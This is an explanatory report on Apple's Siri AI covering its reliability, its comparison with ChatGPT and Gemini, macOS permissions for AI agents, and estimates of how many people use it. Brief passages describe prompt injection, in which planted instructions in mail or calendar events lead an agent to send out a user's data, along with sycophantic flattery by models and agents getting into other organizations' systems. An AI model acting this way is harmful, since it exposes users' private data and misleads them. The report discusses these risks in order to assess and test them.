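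The inflexibility of Apple's fixed list of app actions frustrated the developer of the hiking app, but it also gives some protection. Siri AI has no standard action for bank transfers or purchases in other companies' apps, so an attacker can't use one. But the list includes sending mail and messages, which is enough for an attacker to steal data.

Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Sullivan that autonomous agents "significantly expand the attack surface for prompt injection". Nobody appears to have published a test of how much this applies to Siri AI. A tester would need to plant instructions in mail, messages and calendar events, make ordinary requests, and count how often Siri followed the planted instructions. Until someone does this, there is little basis for calling Siri AI safer or less safe than Copilot or Gemini.

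### Mistakes and who pays for them

An assistant can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In December 2024 Apple Intelligence condensed several BBC News alerts into one iPhone notification, which falsely said that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC complained, and further errors followed, including a summary that named the winner of the world darts final before the match had started. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It restored them later that year as an option, with a warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

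Apple's software wrote the false notification, but it appeared with the BBC's logo, so readers had no particular reason to doubt it. The BBC had to defend its reputation over a sentence it hadn't published, and the man in the headline had even less control over what it said about him.

The mistakes people have reported since Siri AI's release are more mundane. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) describes trouble with simple tasks such as lists and smart home commands, and explains how to go back to the old Siri. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, published the day before, Persaud (2026) found Siri AI better than the old version but inconsistent in how and when it worked.

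Siri AI is far more capable than the old Siri, but it has trouble with shopping lists. One possible reason is that the old Siri ran fixed code for lists, while Siri AI's models have to choose an action each time and can choose wrongly. Nobody outside Apple has shown that this is the cause, but it would explain why some owners want the old version back for the things it did well.

*Проблемы с Siri AI в iOS 27*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports connection failures and a problem with proofreading. When asked to correct mistakes, Siri can write new text instead, and Apple has removed the counter and buttons that let people step through the changes. Users then have to reread the whole text to see what Siri changed. The site is minor and the complaint needs confirming, but it draws attention to the time people spend checking, which is easy to overlook.

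These accounts come from a few writers and unhappy owners, and none includes an error rate. They probably also underreport errors that sound plausible, like those in the news summaries, because users often don't notice them.

Siri AI's errors mostly harm its users, who waste time and miss appointments. They also affect people who never chose to use Siri, such as the guests at a dinner it has moved to the wrong day. Apple risks its reputation, though the beta label gives it some protection from criticism. The $250 million settlement compensates buyers for features that didn't arrive on time, but it doesn't cover wrong answers from those features once people have them.

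### Flattery and companionship

Chatbots can also harm people by being too agreeable. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being told they are right. A model can learn from this to flatter users and endorse their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it too flattering. OpenAI said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

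Apple's executives say they designed Siri AI to avoid this. During the week of WWDC, software chief Craig Federighi and marketing chief Greg Joswiak gave an interview to Laurie Segall's show *Mostly Human*. MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026) reports that Federighi criticized existing chatbots for pursuing engagement and flattering their users. He said they might encourage people to reveal things about themselves, then use this to establish a connection. Asked whether someone could make the new Siri into a boyfriend or girlfriend, he said absolutely not. Six Colors' *Siri won’t be your AI girlfriend* (2026) quotes him as saying that when a person tries, "Siri's 100 percent not into that." Apple told Six Colors much the same in separate conversations that week.

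Apple has a business reason not to encourage emotional dependence on Siri. It makes most of its money from devices and services, and it pays for the servers when people hold long conversations with Siri, so it gains less from each extra hour of chatting than a company whose main product is the chatbot. It still has some incentive, though, because someone who depends on Siri has a strong reason to buy another iPhone.

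Refusing romance is also the easier of the two promises to keep. A developer can train a model to decline a recognizable type of request, and anyone with an iPhone can check the result in a minute. Flattery is harder to remove because it affects answers on every subject. Apple trains its models with rewards for good responses and refined most of them on Gemini's outputs. Either step could introduce flattery. Apple's published evaluations from June include no score for it.

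No independent test of Siri AI's flattery or its refusal of romantic roles seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A simple test of flattery would be to ask Siri the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong opinion, and compare the answers. Dependence would take months to study because it develops over many conversations. A person can also come to rely on an assistant for comfort without treating it as a romantic partner.

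Siri AI's more expressive voices could encourage attachment by making it feel more like company. But unlike ChatGPT, it doesn't seem to carry memories from one conversation to the next, which could discourage attachment. It is probably a less convincing friend because it doesn't follow up on things the user mentioned in earlier conversations, such as a job interview.

The question matters most for children, who get Siri with the device and don't have to seek it out. According to iDrop News' *Apple's Line in the Sand*, the interview also covered new protections for minors. Parents could already use Screen Time, Apple's parental controls, to block a child's access to image creation, the writing tools and the ChatGPT extension. It is unclear how far the new protections affect what Siri AI will discuss with a lonely or distressed 12-year-old, and Federighi's assurance about romance covers only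 part of that.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

On 2 October 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Siri AI, Apple told developers it would make it harder for Mac apps to get Full Disk Access. Macs normally keep apps out of protected data such as mail and messages, and this permission removes most of those barriers at once. Apple says it exists so that backup apps can copy everything, but AI agents ask for it too, because they can help with more if they can read everything. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes Apple's warning that some developers were exposing people's data "without users’ full knowledge and understanding", and that the risk would grow as agents became more capable.

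Apple named no company, but Gruber and others connected the notice with Meta's agent Muse. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, had written that Muse read and uploaded his private messages although he had declined to connect them. But Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, finds Aten's account confusing and cites a developer who tried to reproduce the behavior and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If so, Aten gave Muse permission without realizing what it allowed, which is the problem Apple described.

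Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, discusses the notice alongside several cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems. Those cases make Apple's general worry about agents easier to understand. But they involved outside computers, some during security tests, and a permission screen on a Mac wouldn't have prevented them.

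Apple showed the new controls on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. When someone adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the Mac now suggests choosing specific folders instead, according to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", approve each type of data with a separate red button, turn on the access, enter a password and confirm the change. *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) adds that the menu bar will keep showing which apps have this access. A related permission, which lets an app control other apps and record every keystroke, gets similar controls.

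Gruber defends the change as a protection for users. An iPhone app can't read a person's iMessages even if they agree to everything it asks for, because no such permission exists. He argues that many of the roughly 150 million Mac users assume their computer works the same way, and click OK. In October he feared that Apple would go too far and lock out experts who need powerful tools. After the details came out, he wrote in a post Tsai quotes that the changes gave people "more, not less, control over their Macs". Viticci thinks the changes might help rival agents, since someone who would never give Meta access to their whole disk might give it access to one folder.

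The other reading is that Apple is hindering its competitors. Viticci has some sympathy with this view because Siri AI has comparable access to the Mac without going through the same steps, and doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer notes that users have to exclude apps one by one to keep Siri from accessing them. He doubts that Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but worries about large platform owners using privacy and security arguments to limit competition. In his view, Apple's existing restrictions helped keep the old Siri bad for a decade, because no rival could replace it.

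The details support both readings. Apple left the permission available, kept every approval users had already given, and offered exemptions for backup apps and assistive technology. A company that mainly wanted to drive out rival agents could have done much more. But Tsai points out that an app still can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones it has been granted, so its developer has to guide users through the settings. Apple also removed the shortcut of dragging an app into the list, and it offers no read-only access, which would let an agent search files without being able to damage them. Because old approvals stay in force, these obstacles affect new competitors more than agents people have already installed.

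Prompt injection threatens any agent that reads strangers' emails and can send replies, whoever made it. Apple can argue that Siri AI deserves different treatment because its index stays on the device and Apple's servers delete what they receive. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that an AI company will keep people's data, but it doesn't address prompt injection. If Apple wants Mac users to understand the risk of giving an agent access to all their mail, it should show the same warning when they turn on Siri AI.

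## How well Siri performs against ChatGPT and Gemini

About a dozen reviewers have tried Siri AI since June, and most like it. But few counted its mistakes, and even fewer gave ChatGPT or Gemini the same tasks.

Testers' verdicts are hard to compare, partly because an assistant does several different jobs. Answering which three women in Greek myth shared one eye takes general knowledge or a web search, and every leading assistant has both. Finding a user's hotel loyalty number requires searching their notes, and even the best model will fail if it can't search them. Sending a photo to the user's wife also requires some control of the phone. An assistant can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, so a single success rate depends heavily on how many requests of each sort the tester included.

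### General knowledge and reasoning

Siri AI is probably furthest behind its rivals on hard questions and long tasks. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, a column written after a month with the beta, Viticci (2026) called Apple's models "a far cry" from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and said they felt like models from two years earlier. He spent his first couple of weeks trying to use Siri AI in place of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but decided this was the wrong approach. He thinks Siri AI isn't an agent at all and will disappoint people who want it to do deep research or work alone for a long time.

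Viticci hadn't changed his mind about the models by September, when he wrote in his review of iOS 27 that he couldn't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT "for anything beyond a simple knowledge query". Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer versions of the models he named in July, so Apple has more catching up to do than it did then.

The gap is hard to quantify. Viticci's review says Apple's models are "vastly behind" on benchmarks, but links to a Reddit thread as support. No research group or testing company appears to have published scores for AFM 3 Cloud or Cloud Pro by early December 2026, and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* says Apple hasn't disclosed benchmark performance. Apple's own evaluations compare the models only with their predecessors, and the outside study of its server model predates AFM 3. Cloud Pro's scores therefore can't be compared with those of the current GPT, Gemini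 and Claude models on a standard benchmark. Someone could run one, because developers can send requests to Apple's server models from their own apps.

In one outside test of an on-device model, Simon gave 20 maths problems to Core Advanced and to other models on the same MacBook Pro. Apple's model came last of four, though it used only about a third of the energy of the best open model he ran. Twenty problems is a small sample, and Apple advises developers not to use this model for maths. Siri AI can also send hard questions to a server, so the result is much weaker evidence about the answers a Siri user would get than about the laptop's chip and the model running on it.

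On everyday questions, the gap seems to matter very little. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post written during the beta, describes Siri AI as good enough to replace other chatbots for its author's everyday use, mainly because calling up Siri is easier than opening the ChatGPT app. The author turns to it first for trivia. In *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, Christoffel (2026) describes himself as a casual user who mostly wants AI to replace web search, and he was delighted with the new Siri. Both writers had simple needs that a model from two years ago could have met easily.

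TechRadar published two comparisons of Siri with named rivals. In one, *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*, Graham Barlow gave the released version of Siri five tasks he normally gives ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of OpenAI's chatbot. He was surprised at how good it was. This is a harder test for Siri than repeating Apple's demonstrations, because ChatGPT already did these tasks well enough for him to keep using it. But five tasks are very few, since an assistant that failed half the time would still pass all five about once in every 32 runs of the test.

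The other comparison ran for six weeks during the beta. In TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* (2026), Jason Cipriani describes asking Siri a question on a Mac or an iPad and then giving Gemini the same prompt. Among the published reviews, this is the closest to a head-to-head trial, but he doesn't report which assistant gave better answers, or how often. He writes mostly about convenience. At first he distrusted Siri because, unlike Gemini, it didn't let him choose the model. After he installed the beta on an iPhone, he came to like not having to choose, though he still thinks the choice benefits people who use AI for advanced work such as coding.

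### Finding personal information

Technology writer David Pogue ran the largest trial of the released version. He had used the beta all summer, and when the final version came out in September, he wrote 125 requests and recorded what Siri did with each. Jason Snell's *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Six Colors, 2026) describes "some surprising successes and a few failures" without giving a count. Snell agrees with Pogue that Siri AI works. He thinks the failures show what Apple should work on, especially connecting Siri to more apps, including Health. Apple's list of standard app actions indeed has no group for health.

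Only an assistant that can search Pogue's data could answer many of his 125 questions, such as "What's my driver's license number?" and "What are people waiting on me for?" These two count equally in the total, but the first needs only a simple search, and Pogue can check the result at a glance. To answer the second, Siri has to read through messages, decide which ones ask for something, and work out whether he has already replied. It could give a sensible list that leaves out the most urgent item.

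A week later, Pogue (2026) published part of his Siri history in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*. It covers his requests and Siri's replies over about 24 hours that included dinner with friends, packing, a flight to Austin and a conference. The table sorts 14 of those requests by main task.

| Main job | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| General and local information | The women who shared an eye, the date of a university's family weekend, a driving time with a stop | The nearest food |
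| Personal information | A flight time, a hotel loyalty number, an email about a conference ticket, photos taken at Apple's headquarters, a restaurant from an earlier trip, a contact's old job | A photo of Pogue with Tim Cook |
| Actions | Splitting a bill from a photo, correcting a dictated word, sending a photo to his wife | None |

Siri handled 12 of Pogue's 14 requests, including six of the seven searches for personal information. Most impressively, it used his photos to name the barbecue place he and his wife had visited on their last trip to Austin. Pogue later found the photo himself. Siri also answered a question about a contact's job from an email sent two weeks earlier, and included the years the contact had worked at CNN.

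The failed search was for a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive, which Siri said it couldn't find. Pogue points out that he had never labelled Cook's face in his photo library, which reasonably explains the failure. But he noticed it only because he knew the photo existed. Someone less certain would have concluded that they had never taken it. Reviewers usually test personal search with facts they already know, so they catch mistakes that people with real questions would miss.

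The food request is harder to score. Pogue asked for the closest food of any kind, and Siri sent him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building. A grader judging only by distance might mark the answer correct, but Pogue, who was hungry and had to run another block to his hotel, counted it as a failure. ChatGPT and Gemini might well have made the same mistake, since it seems to come from map data that doesn't show who can enter the building.

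Nobody has published a test of ChatGPT or Gemini on the requests Pogue gave Siri. If he keeps his mail and photos with Google, they might find some of the same answers, but not those in his iMessages. His trial is therefore good evidence that Siri AI finds things in one heavy user's data, but it doesn't show that Siri finds more than its rivals would. His claim that Siri AI replaces most ChatGPT and Claude conversations reflects his own needs, which seem to involve a lot of looking things up.

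### Acting on the device

Siri's lead should be clearest when a request changes something on an iPhone. Techlicious spent a couple of weeks during the beta comparing the new Siri with the old one on everyday tasks. In one test, the reviewer asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri named the ones at 7:33 and 7:36, and when told to turn on "those" too, it did. The task is small, but the old Siri generally couldn't follow a conversation like this. The reviewer called the new version a clear step up, though a couple of its headline features fell flat.

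Viticci found that Siri AI could often carry out several requests from one command, such as setting multiple timers. OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works* relays a more useful example from a June test. A parent can give Siri an email or a badly laid-out flyer listing a season of football matches, and it adds them all to the calendar. ChatGPT or Gemini could easily read the flyer too, but the convenience comes from Siri also having access to the calendar.

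Using the first beta, Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's June keynote with the reviewer's own data. Nearly all worked as well as they had on stage. This is good evidence that Apple didn't fake the demonstrations, which was worth checking after its 2024 marketing. But Apple chose those requests, presumably because they worked, so the results may not hold for others.

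In Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026), Nick Heer reran queries he had first tried on Siri in 2018, so he couldn't have chosen them to suit Siri AI. The first was a request for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office. The old Siri always had trouble with "near my office", but the new one handled it flawlessly.

In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) calls the released version of Siri AI "really capable" but complains that it takes several seconds to pause audio. He thinks the old version was at least a little faster. The extra work of running a language model may explain the delay, which is long enough that someone who wants to stop the music would rather press a button. Most reviews record whether an action succeeded but not how long it took, which favours Siri AI over the software it replaced.

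The fairest comparison for Siri is Gemini on an Android phone, where Google can build it in. Cipriani used a Pixel 10 Pro XL, Google's own phone, and still found Gemini awkward to reach. He had to set the power button to open it, and then kept getting prompts to turn on the microphone. The search bar on the home screen opened Google Search instead of Gemini. TechRadar concludes that Siri's advantage is a consistent experience however people open it. While Cipriani was writing, Google told him that Gemini had replaced its older assistant on all his compatible devices, so some of this may be out of date. He doesn't compare how well the two assistants carry out tasks.

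### Why the reviewers disagree

Most published assessments cover the beta, and several cover its first weeks. The table separates these from assessments of the released version. It includes RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction*, a less enthusiastic account of early testing that calls the new Siri neither groundbreaking nor awful, and two years late.

| Reviewer | Version | What the verdict is based on | Verdict |
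|---|---|---|---|
| Cult of Mac | First beta | Apple's demonstrations with the reviewer's data | Useful, nearly all worked |
| RedShark News | Early beta | Early users' experience | Functional, possibly good enough |
| Techlicious | Beta | Everyday tasks, against the old Siri | Clear step up, unfinished |
| Christoffel | Beta | Over a month of casual use | Met all his main hopes |
| *The New Siri AI* | Beta | Everyday questions | Replaces other chatbots for these, dictation still behind |
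| TechRadar, on Gemini | Beta | Same prompts to both assistants | Simpler and more consistent than Gemini |
| Viticci | Mostly beta | Daily use by someone who relies on agents | Subpar models, unmatched integration |
| TechRadar, on ChatGPT Voice | Release | Five tasks | Better than expected |
| Pogue | Release | 125 requests, then a day's log | Far better than people think |
| Heer | Release | Ordinary use | Really capable, slow at some simple tasks |

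The released version gets better reviews, but the sample is small and the reviewers were different. Pogue says he grew more excited over the summer, which could mean that Siri improved or that he learned what to ask it. Two problems Viticci named in July, technical faults and the lack of support for other companies' apps, might have eased by the release. Developers generally update their apps around the time a new iOS comes out, so he tested Siri when it had the fewest apps to work with. After the release, some people complained about how Siri handled lists and smart home commands.

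Even after release, the new Siri didn't reach everyone at once. According to TechRadar, Barlow had to find Siri in the settings and apply to join a waiting list for the Siri AI beta. Someone who installed iOS 27 without doing this could have kept using the old Siri and might have judged the new one by it.

The reviewers disagree more because they are different kinds of users than because they used different versions of Siri. Viticci's work revolves around desktop agents that can write software, while Christoffel has no interest in building apps with AI or comparing models. They do agree about casual users. In July, Viticci also expected Siri AI to be a huge success and to threaten OpenAI's hold on people who use ChatGPT for free. By September he was calling it "a breath of fresh air," though he still considered its models subpar. He asks whether Siri AI is passable only because Apple gives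 it access that other assistants can't have. The answer makes no difference to a user who wants a hotel number, but it would matter a lot if regulators gave ChatGPT the same access.

Many of these reviewers also write for sites about Apple, whose readers own Apple devices and would like Siri to be good. The reviewers have waited years for a better Siri, and they compare it with a very poor predecessor. Six Colors and Heer both say their main difficulty is remembering that Siri can now do things. That is high praise, but it doesn't show how Siri compares with ChatGPT.

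### How much 125 requests can show

Any trial is a sample of the requests a person might have made, and luck affects the result. If an assistant succeeds on a share p of n requests, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range for its long-run success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z set to 1.96, the range contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such trials. "A few failures" could mean many different scores, so the table covers three possible results for 125 requests. It also covers the 14 requests from Pogue's log and a much larger test of the old Siri. In that test, the investment firm Loup Ventures asked each of four smartphone assistants 800 questions, and Siri answered 78.5 percent correctly (MacRumors, 2018).

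| Successes | Success rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 14 (from Pogue's log) | 86% | 60–96% |
| 100 of 125 (hypothetical) | 80% | 72–86% |
| 110 of 125 (hypothetical) | 88% | 81–93% |
| 120 of 125 (hypothetical) | 96% | 91–98% |
| 628 of 800 (old Siri, 2018) | 78.5% | 76–81% |

A trial of 125 requests is large enough to distinguish a good assistant from a bad one, but too small to rank two good ones. For example, if Siri got 110 right and ChatGPT got 116, they might differ on only ten requests, with ChatGPT alone succeeding on eight and Siri alone on two. Two equally good assistants would produce a split at least that uneven by chance about 11 percent of the time. Results for each of the three jobs would be even less certain, since each job would have only about 42 requests. At a success rate of 90 percent, the margin of error for one job would be about nine percentage points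 either way.

These calculations assume that the requests are a random sample, which none of the reviewers had. The choice of questions can easily matter more than luck. The old Siri scored 78.5 percent on Loup Ventures' questions in 2018. Some years later, Paul Kafasis asked it who had won each Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. 9to5Mac's *Siri failed super-easy Super Bowl test, getting 38 out of 58 wrong* reports that, by the most charitable count, it got 20 of the 58 games right, or 34 percent. Neither result is a good estimate of how often Siri was right in general, though both fairly describe how it handled those questions.

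Pogue wrote his own requests after a summer with the beta, so he knew what Siri could do. He also deliberately chose a hectic day for his log to show Siri's potential, and he knew which assistant he was using when he judged its answers. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recommends Pogue's list to readers who are used to asking Siri only for timers and music. The list works well for that purpose because people learning to use Siri need good examples more than a random sample.

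### What a fair comparison would take

Larger trials are possible. *MacAgentBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models on 676 tasks that involve operating a Mac, using up to three sets of software for controlling the computer, and recorded the cost per task. It didn't include Siri AI, because Apple announced it the month the benchmark came out. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 85 and 90 percent, a tester would need roughly 680 requests for each assistant, about as many as the benchmark has, if each assistant got a different set. Using the same requests for both could reduce that number considerably.

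The tester should take requests from a record of what people really ask and finalize them before trying any assistant. Some should have no answer. Kafasis asked about 60 Super Bowls when only 58 had taken place, which is a simple way to see whether an assistant makes things up. Tom's Guide's *I asked Siri AI and Gemini a series of increasingly bizarre questions* uses deliberately unusual questions instead and, judging by its title, seems meant more to entertain than to measure performance.

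Graders can judge written answers without knowing which assistant produced them if the tester removes clues such as company names. For actions, the tester can inspect the calendar or outbox afterwards to check that the right event changed and nothing else did, and also check how long it took. Each request should run several times, because a language model may choose correctly once and wrongly the next time. The results should also separate the three jobs, so that Siri's access to messages doesn't hide a weak answer to a science question, or vice versa.

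The tester would have to report the device, since not every iPhone runs the same on-device model. ChatGPT and Gemini have free and paid versions that can give very different answers. There are also two reasonable ways to run the comparison, and Siri AI could win the first but lose the second. The first tests what people get today, so each assistant keeps its normal access and the tester connects the accounts that ChatGPT and Gemini support. The second tests which assistant reasons best about personal information, so the tester gives all three the same messages.

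Personal data is the hardest part of a test to prepare. A reviewer can use their own phone, as Pogue did, but nobody else can repeat the test without access to the reviewer's mail. A shared test would need an invented person with years of messages, photos, bookings and appointments that agree with one another, and enough near-duplicates, such as two friends called Ana, to make the searches difficult.

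## From billions of devices to people who use Siri

Apple has more than 2.5 billion devices in active use, which is the first of the two advantages that EMARKETER described in July. By the estimates below, roughly 200 million of them are iPhones that can run Siri AI today. When Apple reported its results in November, it did not say how many owners of those iPhones use Siri AI.

### What Apple counts

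Apple (2026) reported 2.5 billion devices in January, with its results for the last quarter of 2025, up from its previous count of 2.35 billion a year earlier. Apple (2026) announced another record in July, and the company did so again in November, but neither press release gave a new number. On the November call with analysts, executives still cited 2.5 billion. If the total has kept growing by 150 million a year, it is now a little over 2.6 billion.

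AppleInsider mistakenly reported Apple's January count of active devices as "2.5 billion active users". Someone who owns an iPhone, an iPad, a Mac and an Apple Watch adds four to the total, and a family that shares one iPad adds one. Schools and companies own many more devices. Apple's first published count, in 2016, included watches and Apple TV boxes. Apple called a device active if it had used one of the company's services in the previous 90 days, so a tablet used once a month would qualify.

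Most people who own Apple devices probably have an iPhone, and few carry two, so the number of iPhones is a better guide to the number of people. Cult of Mac's *1 in 4 smartphones active worldwide is an iPhone* cites research that puts the number of iPhones at "well over a billion". A reasonable estimate is 1.2 to 1.5 billion.

### From iPhones to working copies of Siri AI

The oldest iPhones that can run Siri AI are the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max. Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018, but outside estimates usually fall between 220 and 250 million iPhones a year. At that rate, Apple has sold 700 to 800 million since the 15 Pro came out in September 2023. At first only the two most expensive new models could run Siri AI, but nearly every iPhone Apple has sold since September 2025 can. If 60 to 75 percent of those 700 to 800 million iPhones can run it and owners have lost or broken a few,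 between 400 and 600 million supported iPhones are in use.

The settlement over Apple's 2024 advertising covers about 37 million iPhones, which gives a rough check on the range. Americans bought them in less than ten months, a rate of 46 million a year. If Americans buy about 30 percent of all iPhones, the worldwide figure would be about 150 million a year, or 500 million since September 2023, which is in the middle of the range.

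The owner must also have installed iOS 27. *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (Miller, 2026) reported that Apple put adoption of the previous version at 74 percent in February, five months after its release. That figure probably refers to iPhones introduced in the previous four years, the group Apple usually lists first, and every iPhone that supports Siri AI is less than four years old. iOS 27 has been out for less than three months, but everyone who bought an iPhone 18 Pro already has it. An estimate of 55 to 75 percent allows for both.

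Region and language rule out many of the rest. iPhone owners in China and the European Union can't use Siri AI, for regulatory reasons that the next section explains, and everyone else needs a device set to English or one of the five languages Apple added in October. Apple doesn't publish iPhone numbers by country, but MacDailyNews's (2026) notes on the November call give Greater China's share of Apple's revenue in the September quarter as 15 percent and Europe's as 28 percent. These shares are only a rough guide, because they include Macs and services, and Apple's European region also includes Britain, India and the Middle East. If the two excluded markets have between a quarter and two-fifths of the supported iPhones, and language rules out about a tenth of the others, about 50 to 70 percent remain.

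| Step | Number left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active Apple devices | More than 2.5 billion | Apple's count, January 2026 |
| iPhones | 1.2–1.5 billion | Estimate from published research |
| iPhones that support Siri AI | 400–600 million | Estimate from yearly sales |
| With iOS 27 installed | 220–450 million | Estimate: 55–75% of supported iPhones |
| In a supported region and language | 110–315 million | Estimate: 50–70% of those with iOS 27 |
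| Used for Siri AI each week | 20–160 million | Illustration: a fifth to a half of owners |

The ranges widen at every step because the low end is the product of the lowest values of all the estimates, and the high end is the product of the highest. Multiplying the midpoints gives about 195 million iPhones able to run Siri AI.

Other devices add fewer people than one might expect. An Apple Watch adds no one, because it needs a supported iPhone nearby. A Mac adds its owner only if their phone doesn't qualify. For example, an iPhone 14 owner with a recent MacBook can use Siri AI on the laptop, and so can Mac owners in the European Union, where Apple withheld it only from iPhones and iPads.

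The last row of the table is the weakest because it isn't based on any measurement. In June 2024 Apple said the old Siri received 1.5 billion requests a day. Its latest count of active devices was 2.2 billion, so the average device received less than one request a day. Apple didn't say how many people made those requests, and a heavy user can easily set ten timers in a day. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people used Siri then, and an even poorer one to how many will hold conversations with Siri AI.

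Age is the largest obstacle in the table, since more than half of all iPhones are too old to qualify. It is also the obstacle most certain to shrink, because people will replace some older phones with ones that qualify every year, whatever happens with regulators. According to MacDailyNews's notes, Apple had its best fiscal year ever for iPhone upgraders. EMARKETER was about right when it wrote that Apple would put AI "within reach of hundreds of millions of people".

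### What the other assistants count

OpenAI, Google and Meta do publish user numbers, but they count users differently. ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), which combines public data with the research group's own US poll. Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app that October. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI, which it offers in WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and a standalone app.

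| Assistant | Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nearly 800 million (August 2025) | Weekly | Active accounts |
| Gemini | 650 million (October 2025) | Monthly | Active users of the app |
| Meta AI | 1 billion (2025) | Monthly | Active users across Meta's apps |
| Siri AI | 110–315 million (estimate, December 2026) | None | iPhones able to run it |

The assistants' figures are all more than a year old and have probably risen since. Monthly counts also make a rarely used product look more popular than weekly counts do, because someone who asks one question a month is in every monthly total but only about one in four weekly totals. None of the companies can count people directly, so a person with separate ChatGPT accounts for work and home may be counted twice.

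Polls avoid both problems by asking people the same question about each assistant. In Epoch AI's poll, about 35 percent of registered US voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24 percent had used Gemini. Meta AI was far behind both, which is surprising if it has a billion users, but Epoch AI notes that Meta is strongest in countries where WhatsApp dominates, and the United States is not one of those countries.

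Apple doesn't yet reach more people than ChatGPT. Even if every owner of a qualifying iPhone used Siri AI every week, its weekly audience would be at most two-fifths of ChatGPT's in August 2025. But Apple may be able to reach each additional person more cheaply, since owners of Apple devices get Siri with a software update and don't have to look for it.

### Who has not yet tried a chatbot

EMARKETER's argument depends partly on people who have never opened ChatGPT, and many people still don't use AI regularly. The share of US voters who reported using AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5 percent in early summer 2025 to 38.9 percent in November. Epoch AI's poll found higher use, with nearly 60 percent of men and 54 percent of women reporting that they had used at least one AI service in the past week. The gap probably comes from the questions, because people who don't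 think of themselves as AI users may still remember using a specific service such as Gemini.

However, these are not the people most likely to own a phone that runs Siri AI. Epoch AI found that younger people and people with higher incomes were substantially more likely to have used AI. Among voters over 65, only 34 percent had used any AI service in the past week, about the same share as used the internet in 2007. Richer people presumably also buy new iPhones more often. If so, Siri AI is first reaching people who already use ChatGPT, and the people EMARKETER has in mind will get it later, when they replace an older phone or a relative passes one on to them.

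The ways people use AI suit Apple better. Of those who had used AI in the past week, 58 percent had used it to look something up, 32 percent for help with writing, 30 percent for advice and only 18 percent for technical tasks. Siri AI's weaknesses in long research and coding therefore matter little to most of the people it might attract.

Epoch AI expects some future growth to come from companies that add AI to products people already use, and gives Google Search and Meta's messaging apps as examples. It also found that growth had moved to other countries, especially India, which had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. Apple is less well placed to benefit from growth in India because its phones are expensive and Siri AI doesn't yet work in Hindi.

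### An experiment with defaults

The best evidence on whether a built-in product wins users comes from web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines why Google has about 90 percent of the market. Google may be better than Microsoft's Bing, but it also pays $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices, which it would be unlikely to do if defaults had no effect.

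In spring 2024, the researchers recruited desktop computer users in the United States and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. Of the 2,354 people who installed it, 1,461 met all the conditions and kept it for two months. Of these, 96 percent mainly used Google. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into a control group and three other groups.

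| Group of Google users | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered most of them $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then had them choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those chose to stay |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those who complied still used Bing after two months |

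When people had to choose, nearly all of them chose Google, which seems to count against the theory that defaults matter. But a third of those who had spent two weeks with Bing kept it after the researchers stopped paying. In an exit survey, 66 percent of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

In the group that changed the default for two days, 66 percent of those who complied were still on Bing after a week. Of those who stayed, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

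Allcott and colleagues put these forces into a model. In simplified notation, the share of people who use the search engine that is not their default is

share = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ(1 − δ))

φ is the share of people who never reconsider the default. Δ is how much better they believe the other engine to be, and is negative if they believe it to be worse. σ is the one-time cost of switching, and δ is the weight they give to the next two weeks compared with the present two, so the factor (1 − δ) spreads the cost over all their later searches. S turns the result into the proportion of attentive people who would switch.

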